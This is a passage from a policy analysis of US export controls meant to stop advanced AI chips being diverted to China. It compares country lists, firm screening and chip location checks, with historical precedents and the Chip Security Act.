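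Some of the projects at risk have no obvious Chinese connection. Indian Defense News mentions Firmus Grid, an Nvidia-backed cloud company that plans two Malaysian data centres to support OpenAI and has agreed to rent computing power to Meta. *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* (Queiroz, 2026) reports that the licence requirement could affect the Brazilian federal government's purchase of a supercomputer. Hendrichs expects telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects to suffer if they want to own their chips, but to suffer less if they rent from an American cloud provider.

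### How governments responded

Malaysia promised to cooperate. Its trade minister urged Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers and share its know-your-customer records, The Rakyat Post reports. The day after the announcement, Singapore said it had begun talks with Washington about "trusted access" for Singapore-based companies. CNA quotes experts who think the listing could push Indonesia to pass a dedicated export-control law and Thailand to implement its existing framework.

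Brazil's government was calmer about the US restrictions. Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips* reports that they had caused no significant concern within the government, though it had not ruled out negotiating or contesting them. Officials also recognised that control over the supply of chips gives the US a great deal of influence.

China objected on behalf of its companies. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry accused the United States of disrupting normal trade between China and other countries. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persists, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). China is the largest trading partner of Malaysia and Brazil, which are both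 listed, so their governments may have to worry about China's reaction if they enforce American rules to get off the list.

None of this shows whether the listing has reduced diversion. Server imports will probably fall, but Nvidia's halt stops legitimate orders as well as those meant for diversion, so a fall wouldn't show that diversion had decreased. Morrison Foerster points out that qualifying shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old rules, so the December figures will include shipments under both the old and new rules. Prosecutions could take years to reveal what smugglers did.

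Even good data from the listed countries could overstate how much listing reduces diversion, because smugglers can reroute chips through other countries. Suppose smugglers moved 1,000 chips a month before the listing, all through the listed countries. If they then moved 200 a month through those countries and 600 through others, diversion through the listed countries would have fallen by 80%, but total diversion by only 20%.

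### Two earlier attempts at a diversion list

BIS considered a list like this in February 2007, when it asked for comments on a new Country Group C for "destinations of diversion concern". It proposed five criteria:

1. the volume of transit and transshipment;
2. inadequate controls on exports and re-exports;
3. a demonstrated inability to control diversion;
4. a government that is not directly involved in diversion;
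5. a government that is unwilling or unable to help the United States intercept goods.

The fourth criterion separated badly policed trading hubs from governments that were themselves smuggling. Many observers thought the United Arab Emirates was the main target, because restricted goods were reaching Iran through Dubai. The Emirates adopted a national export-control law in August 2007. BIS never put any country in Group C and still does not use the letter in its chart of country groups.

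The threat probably contributed to the law, but there were other pressures. A UN Security Council resolution had required all states to control sensitive exports since 2004, and the Council imposed sanctions on Iran in December 2006. BIS was also already targeting individual firms. In June 2006 it had restricted Mayrow, a Dubai trading company, over electronic parts that could be used in roadside bombs.

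The law proved difficult to apply. After passing it, the Emirates took about two years to set up the committee that administers it, and in 2022 BIS named the country as a transshipment point for goods bound for Russia.

Congress revived the idea in the Comprehensive Iran Sanctions, Accountability, and Divestment Act of 2010 (CISADA). The act required the president to designate a country if its government allowed substantial diversion of sensitive goods to Iran. Exporters would then have needed licences to send such goods there, with a presumption of denial. The president could delay the licence requirement if the government was improving its controls. No president appears to have designated a country under the act.

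The 2007 proposal and CISADA provide evidence only about the threat of listing a country, not about the effects of a listing in force. The threat may have gone unused because it was enough on its own, or because listing a friendly trading hub would have done too much damage. The record fits both explanations.

Malaysia also acted quickly under US pressure in 2025, but it didn't close the gap in its controls. Gao and Hawkins's *Malaysia to tighten controls over Nvidia chip flow on US pressure* reported that the trade minister promised tighter monitoring in March after pressure from Washington. In July, Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns* reported a draft US rule that would have restricted chip shipments to both countries. Malaysia announced its permit requirement the same month. But the legal power behind the requirement was narrow, and later that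 year Gigabyte shipped a Malaysian customer the server rack that ended up in Shanghai.

When the Emirates faced the threat of listing in 2007, they could read the criteria and see what to fix. BIS hasn't published criteria for the 2026 list, so Malaysia could pass a strict re-export law next year without knowing whether that would get it removed.

### What the money-laundering grey list does

FATF, which sets standards for combating money laundering, offers much more evidence on listings in force. Its grey list names countries with serious weaknesses in their controls on money laundering and terrorist financing. The government of a listed country agrees to an action plan, and FATF removes the country once it has completed the plan and inspectors have visited to confirm the changes.

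Julia Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listed countries were more likely to pass laws against terrorist financing that met FATF's standard. FATF itself has hardly any power to punish these countries. Morse argues that banks and investors treat them as riskier, which gives their governments a financial reason to comply.

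The estimates of that financial pressure vary widely:

| Study | What it measured | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Kida and Paetzold, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021) | Capital entering 89 emerging and developing countries, 2000 to 2017 | Average fall of 7.6% of GDP after grey-listing |
| Collin, Cook and Soramäki, *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016) | International payments between banks | Up to 10% fewer payments received, no change in the number sent |
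| Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro, *Bank Secrecy in Offshore Centres and Capital Flows* (2017) | International bank flows and an earlier FATF blacklist | No consistent effect |

Kida and Paetzold's figure is very large, and some of it could reflect the problems that led to the listing. They try to correct for this by comparing listed countries with others in similar economic conditions, but a banking scandal could easily both scare off investors and attract FATF's attention. Even a smaller effect would hurt a country that relies on foreign money.

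The studies give some support to the idea that listing countries for chip diversion would change their laws. They give much less support to the idea that it would reduce diversion, because none of them measured whether listings reduced the amount of money criminals laundered. The money-laundering listings that changed laws were also part of a system with published standards, an agreed plan and a way off the list, and the American chip list has none of these.

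### When is a country list worth the cost?

Listing a country takes a government little work. BIS can require licences for all chip exports to Thailand without first investigating every Thai company, and a shipping clerk can see from the address that an order needs one. Listing also gives governments that depend on chip imports a reason to improve their controls.

But much of the saving comes from shifting the burden to other people, because someone still has to review the applications case by case and honest buyers have to wait. How much this matters depends on the share of a country's chips that smugglers divert. The next table uses invented figures for two countries that each import 100,000 chips a year. It assumes that licensing stops 60% of diversion but half of the diversion it stops moves to other countries, that honest buyers wait two months, and that a smuggled chip lasts four years.

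| | 2% diverted | 10% diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Chips diverted before the listing | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Net reduction in diverted chips | 600 | 3,000 |
| Use denied to smugglers' customers | 2,400 chip-years | 12,000 chip-years |
| Use lost by honest buyers | about 16,300 chip-years | 15,000 chip-years |
| Honest use lost for each chip-year denied | 6.8 | 1.25 |

Many people would accept the second tradeoff if they considered a chip in China dangerous enough. The first is harder to defend. But BIS has published no estimate of the diverted share for any of the five countries, so nobody outside the government can tell which column applies to Malaysia or Brazil. Shortening the licensing wait from two months to two weeks would also cut honest buyers' losses by about three-quarters.

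The most serious objection to listing countries is that smugglers can move to unlisted ones. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list, but officials first have to notice the new route, and registering a trading company takes far less time than writing a rule. However, smugglers who move need trusted partners and a plausible buyer, and a large order from a country with few data centres would attract attention. Listing a country therefore probably displaces only some of the smuggling, though the case record doesn't show how much.

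Politics can also weaken a list's effect on governments. WilmerHale mentions a split between US agencies over whether to issue the rule. BIS announced it as President Trump was about to meet President Xi, and an analyst quoted by CNA called it a possible "fresh bargaining chip". If the US kept a country on the list for diplomatic reasons after that country had fixed its controls, other governments would have less reason to fix theirs.

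Juliana Antonelli, the director of a Brazilian institute, argues in *Entre Washington e Pequim* (2026) that the listing does harm beyond causing delays. She accepts that the US security concern is serious, but objects that the listing signals distrust and makes Brazil's technology choices depend on a foreign power. However, Brazil already depended on American chips, so the listing adds paperwork and makes an existing dependence more visible.

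### Screening firms

BIS could screen buyers rather than countries. In an approved-buyer scheme, officials vet a company in advance, and suppliers can then ship to it without a new licence each time. BIS could also use ownership checks to identify buyers that a barred company owns or controls.

US policy on approved buyers is inconsistent. Holland & Knight report that the Remote Access Rule abolished the Data Center Validated End-User programme, which gave access to approved data centres. Yet the rule exempts certain preapproved entities in the Emirates. In 2025 Howard Lutnick, then Commerce Secretary, told lawmakers that allies could buy AI chips if an approved American operator ran the data centre. This condition screens firms rather than countries, but it strongly favours American operators.

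Screening burdens fewer honest buyers than a country list does. Suppose 20 of 1,000 buyers are fronts for smugglers, and screening catches 80% of fronts but wrongly flags 5% of honest buyers. Officials would stop 16 fronts and delay 49 honest buyers. A country-wide licence requirement would delay all 980 honest buyers. Screening would also work in unlisted countries.

The remaining four front companies would get chips, perhaps many. Smugglers can pay a respectable local citizen to own a company on paper. In the Taiwanese case, an inspection of the buyer allegedly failed to stop the scheme, and Gigabyte's rack ended up in Shanghai despite a signed promise.

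A check before the sale also reveals little about what happens two years later. The worldwide data-centre control partly addresses this because it also covers later changes of use. According to National Law Review, the supplier must tell the buyer about the buyer's duty under this control. Suppliers have no similarly easy way to find out whether the buyer complies.

### Checking where the chips are

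Location verification could catch an approved buyer who resells chips. In a ping-based system, a server in a known place sends a message to the chip, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip can be at most about 100 kilometres from the server for each millisecond the round trip takes.

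Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a server in Kuala Lumpur would wait at least 38 milliseconds for a reply from a chip in Shanghai. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away, or 1,500 kilometres if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. A cheat can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster, so they can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not closer.

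The method has gaps. A slow reply might only mean that the network is congested. A reply to a server in Hanoi would have to arrive in under two milliseconds to rule out a site just across the Chinese border. Someone who extracted the chip's secret key could answer from another machine in Kuala Lumpur, and a chip that never connects to the internet won't answer. Inspectors could still ask to see every chip that had stopped replying.

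In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the chip-tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account.

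Cost may not be the main obstacle to tracking chips. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre, concluded in September that pings were the cheapest of the bill's options. Nvidia has since announced that neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show where processors are. It is therefore hard to maintain that tracking is infeasible, at least for customers who install the software and leave it running.

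### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act was close to passing in early December 2026 but was not yet law. It was introduced on 15 May 2025, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*, which also records a 42–0 vote in the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 26 March 2026, though Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes a voice vote. By July the bill was going into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to a news item reproduced in the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026).

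On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the measure in the final defence package, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on the package, but it will probably pass, because Congress has passed a defence package every year for more than half a century.

The Chip Security Act may not require any chip to report its location, although press reports often describe it as a chip-tracking law. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists location pings as one option, alongside periodic audits, certificates from American-owned operators, and other mechanisms that the Commerce Secretary could approve. According to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the committee's 2026 version kept this approach. Eastland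 describes the expected requirement as "location tracking or inventory monitoring".

Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, objects that "periodic" audits don't have to be random or at short notice, so a company could prepare for them. The alleged warehouse of non-working servers in the Super Micro case supports her objection. It would be much harder to fool inspectors who visited at random, checked serial numbers and switched the machines on.

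The committee's text also gives Commerce up to a year after enactment to impose the first requirement, so if the bill became law in December 2026, the requirement might not begin until December 2027. It would apply to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer after that. Chips already in a Malaysian warehouse might have no mechanism, and a smuggler who re-exported them would be unlikely to add one.

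Finally, verification would reveal a diverted chip but not disable it. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require advanced processors to have a licence to operate and to check it before connecting. A smuggled chip could then become useless to its new owner. But the United States could also threaten to switch off a lawful data centre in Brazil or Singapore, which would greatly strengthen Antonelli's complaint about dependence.

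### What each method catches

Location checks work best against physical smuggling. FDD Action (2026), a campaign group that supports the Chip Security Act, cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek trained a model on smuggled Blackwell chips in China. Working location checks could have flagged those chips, but they would not have helped if DeepSeek had rented the same chips in Johor, Malaysia.

Remote access is a big gap in the controls on chip shipments. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls it "a path of least resistance" for barred companies that want to avoid those controls. Research cited by Indian Defense News suggests that data centres abroad, including in Malaysia, supply about 24% of China's AI computing capacity.

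| Situation | Country list | Firm screening | Location checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shell company in a listed country | Forces a licence application | Often catches it | Catch the chips after they move |
| New shell company in an unlisted country | Misses it | Often catches it | Catch the chips after they move |
| Approved buyer later resells | Misses it once the chips have arrived | Misses it until the next review | Catch it |
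| Chinese company rents chips abroad | May reveal it during licensing | Catches it if checks reach the real tenant | Miss it |
| Old chips without a tracking mechanism | Requires a licence for resale, which a smuggler can ignore | Misses private resales | Miss them |
| Local company runs an unapproved training run on lawful chips | Misses it | Misses it unless approval includes checks on use | Miss it |

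A combined system could use each method where it works best:

1. Suppliers and officials would ask for more proof from first-time buyers in countries with a high estimated risk per chip.
2. A buyer in any country could avoid individual licences by passing an ownership check, accepting location checks, and letting auditors see who its large tenants are.
3. If chips stopped replying, inspectors would visit at short notice. A buyer who could not account for them would lose its approval.
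4. BIS would list a whole country only if its government repeatedly failed to act on such cases, and would publish what the government had to do to get off the list.

Under this system, Malaysian and French companies in Johor could earn some of the treatment that American companies now get automatically. The system would also gradually produce data that the present list lacks on the share of chips that go missing in each country. Singapore's talks on trusted access might lead to something similar, although neither government has published terms.

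Small buyers would probably find it hardest to join. A university that wants 200 chips can't maintain a compliance department, so it would need a simpler route, perhaps through an approved operator that hosts its servers. The tenant audit is the step most likely to fail, because operators often don't know, or can't disclose, who is using the chips. Auditors would have to trace the contracts to the company whose code is running, and they would need the power to refuse approval when a tenant in the chain won't answer.
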